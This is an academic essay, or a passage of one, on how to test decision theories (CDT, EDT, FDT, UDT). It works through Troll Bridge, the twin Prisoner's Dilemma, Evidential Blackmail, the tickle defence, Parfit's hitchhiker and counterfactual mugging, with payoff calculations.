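Random exploration may lead the agent to take a disastrous action. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions between the same two options and explores in 1% of them, choosing each option with equal probability. It will try the option it normally refuses about five times. These trials are useful if it refuses the option because of a spurious belief, but if the option is lethal, the agent has only a 0.7% chance of never trying it. Reducing the exploration rate to 0.01% cuts the chance of a fatal trial to about 5%, but also leaves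 only about a 5% chance of testing a spurious belief even once.

The agent can't exempt the options it thinks are dangerous, because its estimate of the danger may be the belief that needs testing. If it spaces the trials further and further apart, as in bounded inductive rationality, the average loss per round from testing approaches zero. This works when every loss is bounded and another round always follows, but not when a single trial can be fatal. A designer could tell the agent which options are lethal, but the theory would then rely on the designer for some of the estimates it was supposed to supply.

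Exploration can also mislead an agent about the effects of its regular behaviour. *Embedded Agency* describes an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A random theft might go unforeseen and unpunished, so exploring could teach the agent that stealing is a good strategy. But if the agent's policy were to steal, the interviewer would not hire it.

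*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* has a similar example with the two bills. Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes, plus a bonus of $100 times the probability a predictor assigned to its taking the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so neither can tell when the agent will explore. In any round, the bonus is the same whichever bill the agent takes, so the agent learns that taking the $10 is worth $5 more. It ends up with little more than $10 a round, while an agent that reliably took the $5 would earn about $105. A causal decision theorist would say the agent has learned the truth, since taking the $5 doesn't raise that round's bonus. The example counts against exploration only if the agent's estimates should reflect logical dependence.

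Early exploration is an attempt to fix this. The agent uses an early stage of its own logical inductor to decide when to explore, and even a fairly weak predictor can work out that stage's output. The predictor can then foresee the agent's random acts, so the agent can learn that the bonus rises when it takes the $5. But by the time the agent chooses, it also knows from its later beliefs whether it will explore. If it won't, it assigns the refused act a probability close to zero, and conditioning on that act becomes unreliable again. The agent could keep using its early beliefs for the estimate, but it would then ignore everything it has learned since.

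### Supposing a different program

Another approach is for the agent to imagine having a different program, B, that takes the other option. The agent can suppose this without contradiction, whereas supposing that its own program, A, returns something A does not return is contradictory. A proof that A takes the $5 does not settle what happens if the agent runs B, so the spurious argument does not arise and the agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

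It is hard to decide which program B is. It could be a copy of A with an exception written in for this one decision, or it could be the program the agent would most probably have had, given that it takes the other option. The second choice requires us to suppose that the programmers did something different in the past.

Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that the left path gives a reward of 10 and the right path gives 5. A program that goes right despite this experience might be most likely in a world where going right often gives 100. An agent that bases its estimate on that world may go right. This is the cosmic-ray mistake in reverse. The agent again includes in its estimate whatever would have led it to choose the option, but this time that makes the option look too good.

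A defender of this approach can reply that it is even stranger to imagine a program that maximises payoffs but returns the worse option. That is a reasonable complaint about logical counterfactuals, but it doesn't help the agent choose B.

### Troll Bridge

The essay *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, presents a harder test. An agent can cross a bridge or go through a stream. Crossing safely is worth 10 and the stream is worth 0. If PA proves a contradiction, a troll will blow up the bridge under the agent, which is worth −10. If PA is consistent, an agent that crosses gets 10.

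Suppose the agent performs the act with the highest payoff it can prove, and its proof search is designed to avoid the five-and-ten trap. Let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that S is provable and the agent crosses anyway.
2. According to its program, the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields 10 or 0.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for an act that the agent really performs, so PA is inconsistent.
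4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
6. PA also proves that the stream yields 0, so the agent does not cross.

An agent that acts only on proofs has a good reason to stay off the bridge. If PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that crossing is safe. But this doesn't justify being certain that the bridge would explode. The agent reasons as if its decision to cross could make arithmetic inconsistent.

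The essay's second version tests an agent that can weigh risks and whose probabilities respect every proof. The agent crosses if its probability of crossing is zero (a form of the chicken rule), and otherwise maximises expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If q is the probability that a crossing would happen for this reason, crossing should be worth 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q, so the agent should cross whenever q is below 1/2. Instead, by a similar argument from Löb's theorem, the agent is certain that crossing is worth −10. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion's utility were only −0.000001.

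Experience does not reliably help. An exploring agent with a logical inductor might cross successfully for a long time and then stop on the day it discovers the argument, according to the essay, which omits the proof for this case. A simple learner that does no logical reasoning can keep crossing if it starts optimistic enough.

The essay compares the problem to the Smoking Lesion, since in both cases an internal fault would cause both the act and the harm. Troll Bridge is the better test because the agent derives the damaging belief from its own program, so the tester does not have to supply statistics that are false of the agent. The original version also meets the fairness condition, because the payoff depends only on whether the agent crosses and on a fact of arithmetic. In the later versions, the troll considers why the agent crosses, so a defender could reasonably discount the lost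 payoff, but the agent's estimate would still be wrong because a deliberate crossing would have been safe.

In a comment on the essay, one reader argues that the agent's reasoning is sane. To cross, the agent must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. The reply compares this to chess, where a player has to work out where a move leads before she can call it insane. If she starts by assuming that only an insane version of herself would make the move, her reasoning may be circular, because the move looks insane only as a result of her avoiding it. This seems right as a criticism of the agent's estimate, although the reply acknowledges that working out the consequences first would not by itself get the agent across the bridge.

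The chicken rule therefore blocks one kind of spurious proof but makes another possible. Dropping it would bring back the five-and-ten problem, which is much more common. Imagining a different program may not avoid the troll either, because the troll could punish a program that crosses only through a specially written exception. The essay considers whether Troll Bridge is too hard and we have to accept failure there. A designer might accept this, since nobody claims such trolls are common. But anyone who requires correct estimates for every option should still count it as a failure, because the agent's error follows from its own rules and a long record of safe crossings may not correct it.

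## Testing whether it tells logical dependence from mere correlation

To estimate the value of an option it doesn't take, an agent has to decide what else would be different if it took that option. A good theory should include everything that depends on the output of the agent's own computation, including forecasts of its choice and the choices of its copies, but not events that are merely correlated with the choice. CDT risks missing some of these dependencies, and EDT risks treating mere correlations as dependencies, so a tester needs at least one problem for each mistake.

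### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Two copies of a deterministic program play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma without communicating. Each cares only about its own payoff and knows that the other is a copy.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

A CDT agent assigns some probability p to its twin cooperating and holds p fixed while comparing its own acts. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects whatever p is. Its twin does the same, and each gets 1. Two EDT agents would cooperate and get 2 each, because each treats its own cooperation as evidence that its twin will cooperate. Two FDT agents would also cooperate, because setting the output of their shared function changes both acts. The problem can therefore identify a theory that ignores the dependence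 between the twins' choices, but it can't separate EDT from FDT.

The twin need not be perfect. Let q be the probability that it makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. Then

- cooperating is worth 2 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 2q
- defecting is worth 1 × q + 3 × (1 − q) = 3 − 2q

Cooperating and defecting have the same expected value when q is 0.75. When q is 0.8, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. When q is 0.7, cooperating is worth 1.4 and defecting 1.6. A theory that cooperates with every agent that roughly resembles it is therefore as faulty as one that defects against an exact copy.

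The threshold depends on the payoffs. In a version by Yudkowsky and Soares, mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 each, mutual defection pays $1,000 each, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000 while the other player gets nothing. Cooperating is better whenever q is above 50.05%, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. The thresholds match because the two problems have the same structure, as David Lewis showed in 1979.

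### The case for defecting

Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce all hold that it is rational to defect even against a perfect copy. They argue from dominance, as they do in Newcomb's problem. The agent can't affect what its copy does, and it gets 1 more by defecting whether the copy cooperates or defects.

Another argument for defecting appeals to what the agent would do if it knew more. The argument goes back to Nozick, and Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* sets out the version for Newcomb's problem. Applied to twins, the argument is that an agent that learned its twin's choice would defect, whatever that choice was, and since the agent already knows this, it should defect now. But an agent that has learned its twin's choice is no longer in the same position as its twin, unless the twin has also learned the agent's choice. In that case, if the two match perfectly, the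 agent can already infer its own choice from what it has learned.

Soares and Fallenstein accept that if a programmer can rewrite one copy after the copying, CDT is right to advise her to make that copy defect. But she changes only one of the programs, whereas an agent that is merely deciding cannot make its program differ from its twin's.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the CDT agent's reasoning to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. A causal decision theorist can accept the comparison, because calculators do sometimes malfunction, but then only a malfunctioning copy could collect the payoff of 3 for defecting alone. It isn't obvious why an agent that expects to work properly should care about that payoff. The usual answer is that the twin's choice is already settled, but if both programs are deterministic, the agent's own choice is already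 settled too.

### Match rates that mislead

This test requires knowing how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if the agent cooperates than if it defects. With these payoffs, cooperating is better only if that difference exceeds one half. For a twin that matches the agent 80% of the time whether the agent cooperates or defects, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The overall match rate is not enough to run the test. Suppose 90% of people cooperate and an organiser pairs them at random. Two strangers then match 82% of the time, which is above the threshold of 75%, but neither choice gives any information about the other, so the difference is zero. Cooperating is worth 1.8 on average and defecting 2.8.

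The reason the players' choices sometimes differ also matters. If the other player is an exact copy with probability r and otherwise tosses a fair coin, cooperating is worth 1 + r and defecting is worth 2 − r, so cooperating is better when r is above one half. When r is 0.6, the players match 80% of the time, and the values are again 1.6 and 1.4. EDT and FDT agree in this case because all the dependence comes from the shared program.

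Now suppose the 80% comes from upbringing. In half of all towns about 89% of people cooperate out of habit, in the other half about 89% defect, and the organiser pairs people from the same town. An EDT agent that applies the 80% to itself cooperates. An FDT agent finds no link between the other player's habit and its own calculation, so it defects. This test has the same fault as the Smoking Lesion. An agent that calculates its choice isn't following its town's habit, so the statistics may not apply to it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the Smoking Lesion misleads the EDT agent about itself, and they recommend that philosophers abandon the problem. A fair test needs a correlation that still holds when the agent knows how it chooses.

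### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein constructed a case to meet this need. An artificial agent has invested in a company and believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would force out the chief executive and cost the agent $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has the agent's source code and can predict it perfectly. She finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay her $100 million on receiving a certain message. She sends the message only if one of these is true:

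- there is no scandal, and the agent will pay
- there is a scandal, and the agent will not pay

The message describes this procedure and includes a request for the money. An EDT agent that receives it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays, although paying can't prevent a scandal.

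The cost of this reasoning is clearer when we compare policies.

| Policy | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | no message, lose $150 million | message, pay $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if asked | message, lose $150 million | no message, lose nothing | $0.6 million |

The scandal is equally likely under both policies, so an agent that pays gives up $99.6 million on average and gets only good news in return. An agent that refuses receives the message only after the damage is done. This is why, among agents who receive the message, those who pay lose less, which a defender of EDT could cite in favor of paying.

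Both CDT and FDT agents refuse, but for different reasons, so a test that records only whether the agent pays won't distinguish them. Yudkowsky and Soares show the difference with a smaller version, in which the bad news is a termite infestation and the demand is $1,000. Suppose an agent has refused to pay and has termites, and we ask what would have happened if it had paid. A CDT agent answers that it would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost another $1,000. This implies that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. An FDT agent answers that the letter would never have come.

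Evidential Blackmail counts against standard EDT, but it doesn't show that every theory based on conditional probability will pay. EDT pays because it conditions on the act after it has already updated on the message. An agent that ranked whole policies before receiving any message, and valued each one by conditioning on that policy, would get the figures in the table and refuse to pay.

### The tickle defence

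Some evidential decision theorists argue that a sufficiently self-aware agent would not be misled by correlations. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed this idea, known as the tickle defence. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) illustrates it with a case in which you feel a tickle in your little finger if and only if the predictor has filled box B. Once you have checked for the tickle, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

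Eells argued that rational agents always have something like a tickle, such as the urge to smoke in the Smoking Lesion. If a common cause produces both the agent's choice and some other event, it can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. She can know these by reflection, and once she does, her choice is no further evidence of the other event.

The defence also makes EDT take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Jeffrey applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma. He thought that by the end of her deliberation, a prisoner knows her own preference, and so already knows nearly everything she could learn from her act about the other prisoner. She should therefore defect. If the defence succeeds completely, EDT no longer treats mere correlation as a reason to act, but it also ignores logical dependence that it should take into account.

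Deliberation would have to remove nearly all of the correlation before taking both boxes became the better option. In Huttegger's example, the agent starts out thinking that box B is 90% likely to be full if she takes one box and 10% likely if she takes both. Taking one box is then worth $900,000 and taking both $101,000. Taking both becomes better only when the gap between the two probabilities falls from 0.8 to below 0.001.

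Brian Skyrms argued that she may never get there. In his model, she shifts probability towards whichever act currently looks better, and the gap closes only as she becomes sure of what she will do. If she starts out undecided, she drifts towards one-boxing, and the gap narrows as she becomes surer of it. When the gap reaches about 0.001, the two acts are equally good, so she stops, almost certain that she will take one box.

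Huttegger instead lets the gap keep shrinking for as long as the agent's choice is still evidence about the box. She has no reason to stop thinking just because two acts are equally good at some moment, since further reflection could still reveal something relevant. Once the gap falls below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better, so she reverses direction and ends up certain that she will take both.

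Huttegger restricts this result to agents who act "with integrity", meaning that they choose purely from their beliefs, their utilities and a decision rule they accept. If the predictor knows something about how the agent chooses that she can't discover by reflection, some of the gap may remain. This raises again Lewis's question of what a partly rational agent should do. Huttegger replies that he wants to compare the best versions of the two theories. That is reasonable when comparing ideals, but a tester judging a limited agent can't assume that it has the self-knowledge the defence requires.

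### Whether blackmail defeats the defence

Soares and Fallenstein claim that the tickle defence doesn't apply to Evidential Blackmail, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue the same about the termites. Their EDT agent pays even if she has perfect self-knowledge and is almost sure that she will pay. As long as she trusts the letter, she is certain that there are termites if she refuses and none if she pays, and no amount of reflection can narrow the gap between those two probabilities. She doesn't pay only if her probability of paying is zero, because then she can't consider it at all.

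This argument assumes that the predictor foresees what the agent does, including its accidents. Suppose instead that the researcher in the scandal case predicts only what the agent's program recommends, and that the agent occasionally does the opposite through an accident she can't foresee. If the program recommends paying, the message comes only when there is no scandal, so an accidental refusal costs nothing, while paying costs $100 million. An EDT agent with accurate beliefs would therefore prefer to refuse, so a program that recommends paying can't be following EDT correctly. If the program recommends refusing, the message comes only when there is a scandal, and an accidental payment raises the loss from $150 million to $250 million. The agent would therefore still prefer to refuse.

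Evidential Blackmail defeats the tickle defence if the predictor is infallible about acts, but not if she predicts only the result of the agent's deliberation and the agent can deviate from it. Anyone who uses the case against EDT should specify which kind of predictor it involves. In the infallible version, EDT also has difficulty with a deterministic agent that knows it will pay, because refusing then has probability zero.

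### What the graph has to contain

An FDT agent can avoid both mistakes if somebody gives it the right graph of what depends on what. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that would use the same kind of graph and set the node for the agent's algorithm to whole policies instead of acts.

If an opponent copies the agent 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite, the graph needs two arrows into the opponent's act, one from the agent's algorithm and one from a random event. Searching for exact copies of the agent would not produce this graph, because the opponent isn't an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein add that some algorithms may correlate with the agent's without referring to it, and that others may use a poor model of it. Each needs an arrow of the right strength, and no general method exists for finding those arrows.

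Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that CDT has an advantage here, because Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. An experimenter can learn what a switch does by flipping it at random, but she can't make a deterministic program give a different output on the same input, and if she edits the program, she has a different one. She can compare two programs on many inputs, but this gives her only a correlation, and she still has to decide whether it reflects logical dependence.

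Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent cannot avoid impossible suppositions in Newcomb's problem by imagining that it runs a different program, though this works in the five-and-ten problem. The predictor modelled the agent's actual function, so the agent would also have to imagine her predicting as if that function behaved differently.

A thought experiment that Yudkowsky published in 2010 suggests a partial test. A CDT agent would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it were offered before the predictor examined the agent, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill box B. The agent would decline a binding commitment not to smoke, even if it were offered before the cancer developed, because the commitment would have no effect on the lesion. More generally, we can ask whether an event would change if the agent had fixed its choice before anyone copied or examined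 the agent. By this test, the twin's choice depends on the agent's choice and the scandal does not. But the test misses some logical dependence. If two species independently arrived at the same decision program, a commitment by a member of one would have no effect on the other.

### When two systems run the same computation

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* questions whether there is any fact for the graph to represent. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows the same digits but displays a minus sign exactly when ours does not. For 6288 + 1048, ours shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336. The two run the same algorithm if people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, but different algorithms if the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign. MacAskill thinks that only people's interpretation of the display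 settles which is the case. If he is right, whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm also depends only on interpretation, and FDT's advice is indeterminate.

A defender of FDT can reply that the two systems don't need to run the same algorithm. An opponent that always does the opposite of the agent depends on it just as much as one that always copies it. Likewise, anyone who sees 7336 on our calculator can predict −7336 on the foreign one, however people there read the sign. The agent needs to know how the other system's output varies with its own, which it can know without deciding whether the algorithms are the same. Yudkowsky and Soares say they refer to a shared function only to simplify the exposition and take no position on what sort of thing a computation is.

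This answers the example, but not the more general worry that, with enough freedom of interpretation, we could treat almost any complicated process as running almost any program. For example, a long enough list pairing patterns of ripples on a pond with the answers to sums would let us treat the pond as a calculator. A sensible restriction is that the interpretation must be fixed in advance and must not do the calculation itself. Reversing a minus sign meets this condition, but the pond list does not, because whoever writes it has to work out the sums. There is no precise limit on how much work an interpretation may do, but the restriction is probably clear enough for twins and predictors in test problems.

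MacAskill also objects that no sharp line separates a statistical regularity from a prediction, although FDT treats them very differently. We can imagine a series of forecasters in which the first looks only for a lesion, another checks a few personality traits, and the last simulates the agent's whole brain. FDT's advice has to change somewhere in the series.

A change in advice is not a problem by itself, since any theory's advice changes when one option overtakes another. In the example where the other player is a copy with probability r, the advantage of cooperating is 2r − 1, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1 as r increases. The objection has more force against the assumption that we can measure r. If a forecaster relies on a personality test, we have to determine how much of her success comes from tracking the agent's reasoning and how much from other facts about the agent.

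### Agents that cannot read their own code

FDT's formula refers to the output of the agent's own decision function. A program can refer to its own function because a program can contain an accurate description of itself. A person can't read her own source code, so she can't look up which function she computes, let alone check whether someone else computes the same one.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people sometimes notice when others are predicting them and take account of it, so the human brain must have usable methods. This shows that the task is possible, but not how to do it well. Their analysis of the Smoking Lesion is a more useful reply. The agent there doesn't know whether she has the preferences of someone with the lesion or of someone without it, so she doesn't know which of two decision functions she runs. Her graph includes both functions, and the lesion determines which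 one controls her act. If p is the probability that the function she is considering controls her act, smoking is better by p × $1,000, so she smokes. FDT can therefore handle uncertainty about one's own code, provided that the agent can list the possibilities and assign them probabilities.

Nobody could write out such a list for a human brain. A person facing someone who seems to think as she does can probably make only a rough guess at r, but sometimes that is enough. If she puts r at about 0.3, she should defect when the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, but cooperate in the version with $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation, where any r above 0.001 is sufficient.

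### Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

Arif Ahmed devised cases that create a similar problem for CDT without twins or predictors. In one of them, an agent is certain that determinism is true, and must either raise its arm or keep it down. Each act is a bet on the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that the arm stays down. Kment gives these payoffs:

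| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

If the agent raises its arm, the claim is false and it loses $1. If it keeps its arm down, the claim is true and it wins $1. A CDT agent can't affect the past or the laws, so it holds the probability of the claim fixed and calculates that raising its arm is $9 better whether the claim is true or false. It therefore raises its arm and is certain to lose $1. An EDT agent keeps its arm down, which Ahmed and Kment both think is the only rational choice.

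A causal decision theorist might blame the way the agent imagines acting differently. In a deterministic world, a different act requires a different past or different laws. On Lewis's account, the past stays almost exactly the same and a small violation of the actual laws allows the new act. Another of Ahmed's cases targets this account. An agent is confident that L, a deterministic system of laws, is true. It can assert or deny L, and it gets 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Suppose it asserts L, and L is true. On Lewis's account, if it had denied L, the laws would have been violated, so L would have been false and the denial true. CDT therefore never ranks asserting L above denying it, however confident the agent is that L is true.

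The alternative is to keep the laws fixed and let the past differ slightly. This gives the right answer in both of Ahmed's cases, but Kment devises a bet that defeats it. The payoffs are the same as in the table, but the claim is now about what the laws, whatever they are, guarantee when combined with the exact, actual state of the universe yesterday. Imagining a slightly different past doesn't change what follows from the actual one. The CDT agent therefore holds the probability of the claim fixed, raises its arm, and loses again.

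Kment concludes that CDT misdescribes why causation matters to choice. He imagines that you and Mary each have a button, and pressing either one will improve the world. You are sure that Mary will press hers later today. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement, but that is no reason to press it, because the world will improve anyway. He proposes that an agent should hold fixed every fact that its decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and ask what each act would lead to given those facts.

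If the unaffected facts leave every option open, this amounts to following CDT. If they already determine the act, the agent should assess each option on the assumption that it is compatible with them, which amounts to following EDT. An agent that is unsure which case it is in should average the two assessments, weighting each by how likely it thinks that case is. In the arm-raising bet, the agent is certain that the unaffected facts determine its act, so it keeps its arm down. Kment accepts that his theory disagrees with orthodox CDT about some versions of Newcomb's problem and requires restricting the dominance principle.

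The proposal reduces to EDT for an artificial agent that is certain its program and inputs determine its choice. Such an agent would cooperate with its twin. But it seems the agent would also pay in Evidential Blackmail, because once the message has arrived, paying is compatible with the unaffected facts only if there is no scandal.

FDT suggests a different solution, in which the agent can hold both the past and the laws fixed and suppose that its decision function returns something else. What yesterday's state leads to depends partly on what that function returns today, so the graph has an arrow from the function to the claim about the arm, and the agent keeps its arm down. The graph has no arrow from the function to L or to the scandal, so the agent asserts L and refuses to pay. These answers are right, provided that someone has drawn the arrows correctly.

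## Testing whether the agent keeps to its earlier plans

A predictor usually forecasts the agent's choice some time before the agent makes it, and the agent may learn things in between. What it learns can change which act looks best, even though its preferences stay the same. A good decision theory should not leave an agent wishing it could stop its later self from following the theory, so the agent should have no reason to pay for a device that holds it to a plan. The agent should also have no reason, by its own standard, to replace its way of choosing, a condition called reflective stability.

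People bind themselves for many reasons unrelated to decision theory. For example, a smoker who expects a craving might lock her cigarettes away. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* sets out conditions that exclude such cases. The agent ranks possible worlds in the same order throughout, revises its beliefs by conditioning on what it learns, and knows that it does so and that it will choose rationally at every step. If the agent still wants to bind itself, its decision theory is the likely cause.

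### Parfit's hitchhiker

The simplest test goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the version used by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She can't enforce the deal, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent will pay. The agent cares only about money and its life, and counts death as a loss of $1,000,000. The two policies have these expected values:

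- pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990
- don't pay: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −$990,000

Once in the city, a CDT agent reasons that paying can't affect a lift it has already had, and keeps the money. An EDT agent also keeps the money, because it already knows that it survived and paying would give it no new evidence. Each can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly say that it will pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them behind. In the desert, either agent would give up to $979,010 for a device that forced it to pay on arrival, an amount that conveniently measures how badly its theory fails the requirement. An FDT agent pays without such a device, because the driver's judgement depends on what the agent's decision function returns in the city.

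### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who pays has survived, but an agent that pays in counterfactual mugging gets nothing in return. The agent pays the predictor $100 if a fair coin lands heads. She gives out $10,000 only if it lands tails, and only to agents she expects would have paid on heads. If her forecasts are perfect, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 before the toss, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0.

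If the predictor's forecasts are right with probability p, paying is worth 5,000p − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − p), so paying is the better policy whenever p is above 50.5%, which is only slightly better than chance.

Now suppose the coin lands heads. CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay, because the $10,000 was available only on tails. A UDT agent pays, since it chose its policy by the probabilities it had before the toss. An FDT agent's choice depends on how one reads FDT's formula. The agent refuses if it first discards the tails outcome, but pays if it evaluates the output of its function across both outcomes.

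Refusing has intuitive appeal because an agent that pays on heads knows, when it pays, that it will be $100 poorer than if the predictor had never approached it. The usual reply is that paying does better on average, but the agent on heads will not receive the average. The test has to be a single play, because if the game were going to recur and the predictor learned from each payment, even a CDT agent might pay in order to influence her later forecasts.

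In the standard description of the mugging, the coin landing changes the agent's probabilities but not its preferences. The agent may seem to have stopped caring about what happens on tails, but it still prefers a world in which it gets $10,000 to one in which it gets nothing. The mugging therefore meets Schwarz's conditions and is a proper test of the requirement. Whether the requirement is reasonable here is a separate question.

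### Keeping a plan and wanting to be bound

Philosophers who study sequences of choices distinguish naive, sophisticated and resolute agents. A naive agent adopts the plan that looks best and may abandon it later. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and adopts only plans it expects to carry out. A resolute agent carries out a plan because it adopted the plan, an approach Edward McClennen defended in 1990. The three agents fare as follows in counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor.

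| Way of choosing | Plan before the toss | Act on heads | Average payoff | What it would give to be bound to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | pay | refuse | $0 | nothing, because it expects to keep to its plan |
| Sophisticated | refuse | refuse | $0 | up to $4,950 |
| Resolute | pay | pay | $4,950 | nothing |

A tester who checks only for broken plans will pass the sophisticated agent, because it never breaks one. The naive agent will also pass if the tester checks only how much it would pay for a binding device, since it would pay nothing. A proper test therefore involves giving the agent accurate beliefs about its own later choices, as in a calibrated problem, and then finding out how much it would pay for the device.

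### The timed Prisoner's Dilemma

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that can rewrite its own program. It starts out following CDT and will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself.

1. At time 1 the agent may rewrite itself.
2. At time 2 somebody copies it.
3. At time 3 the agent and its copy may each rewrite themselves.
4. At time 4 they play.

At time 1 the agent's choice of program affects both players. If the agent keeps CDT, both will defect and it will get a payoff of 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will cooperate too and the agent will get 2. CDT therefore recommends giving up CDT, and the agent would accept a loss of up to 1 to do so.

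Suppose the agent misses this chance. At time 3 it can no longer affect what its copy does, so it prefers to defect, as CDT agents do against any twin, and doesn't change its program. The copy does the same, and each gets 1. The agent has learned nothing surprising since time 1, and its goals haven't changed.

Soares and Fallenstein explain the reversal by saying that what an agent aims at depends on both its preferences and how it imagines other choices. They call this combination an "optimization target". A CDT agent's target changes over time because, at each moment, the agent imagines changing only the future. The agent at time 1 foresees this change in its target and wants to prevent it.

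A CDT agent that can modify itself repairs only some of its faults. According to Soares and Fallenstein, CDT advises the agent to become one that always does what causal reasoning would have judged best at the moment of rewriting. If it rewrites itself at noon, it will cooperate with copies made in the afternoon but defect against copies made in the morning. (Their Retro Blackmail case involves somebody who holds the agent's original code.) The new program would not choose to rewrite itself again, so it seems to be reflectively stable. Stability is not enough to make a theory good, however, because this program does badly in every problem that began before noon.

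A causal decision theorist can correctly reply that the situation changed in an important way at time 2, since the agent lost its influence over the copy. This explains why the advice changes, but the agent still has a reason to pay at time 1.

### Ranking policies

The obvious fix, which Soares and Fallenstein call policy selection, is to have the agent make the choice it would have committed to in advance. Like UDT1.1, the agent ranks whole policies before it takes any observation into account. In counterfactual mugging, it calculates beforehand that "pay on heads" has an expected value of $4,950, so it pays when it sees heads.

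One argument for policy selection is that it can only help. Doing whatever looks best after each observation is itself a policy, so an agent that ranks policies can always behave like one that updates, while an agent that updates can't always behave like one that ranks policies. This is correct as long as we judge the two agents before they observe anything. But an agent that has already seen heads will notice that its way of choosing has cost it $100.

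Policy selection does not fix every problem with CDT. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the agent has nothing to observe, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action, and a CDT agent that ranks policies after the copying still defects. It also needs to account for the logical dependence between its choice and the copy's.

The idea is older than UDT. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 that agents should evaluate whole courses of action, and they describe a procedure that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010 as similar to Dai's. Gauthier's view is weaker than UDT because he would have an agent carry out a plan only if it still expects to do better than it would have done with no such plan. The hitchhiker in the city meets this condition, since it would be dead without the plan, but the agent that has seen heads doesn't, since it would still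 have its $100. Somebody who finds it obvious that the hitchhiker should pay and absurd to pay the mugger can therefore defend both judgments on principle, although refusing the mugger lowers the agent's expected winnings before the coin toss by $4,950.

### Twins with different roles

A theory can recognise logical dependence and still fail the requirement if it ranks acts. Suppose somebody copies a deterministic agent and tosses a coin to decide which twin is the guard and which is the inmate. Each learns its role, and then they play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The inmate gets the usual payoffs, and the guard gets 1 more in every case. The extra 1 doesn't affect which act is better for either of them.

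Suppose an FDT agent ranks acts and has learned that it is the guard. It evaluates cooperating by supposing that its decision function returns "cooperate" on the input "guard". The inmate's act depends on what the same function returns on the input "inmate", and a function can return different things on different inputs. The agent therefore treats the inmate's act as fixed and defects. The inmate reasons the same way and also defects.

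| Policy of both twins | Guard gets | Inmate gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in either role | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Defect only as guard | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Defect only as inmate | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Defect in either role | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Before learning its role, the agent would prefer to cooperate in either role, which is worth 1 more on average than what it will actually do. It would therefore replace act-level FDT with a theory that ranks policies. Adding a deeper computation to the agent's diagram as a common cause of both outputs doesn't help, because the agent sets the output for "guard" directly, and setting a variable cuts it off from its causes.

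The objection is sound against the formula that ranks acts, but it does not apply to the version that Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer, which ranks policies. Anyone who claims that FDT endorses itself should therefore say which version they mean.

### Whether failing to bind oneself is a fault

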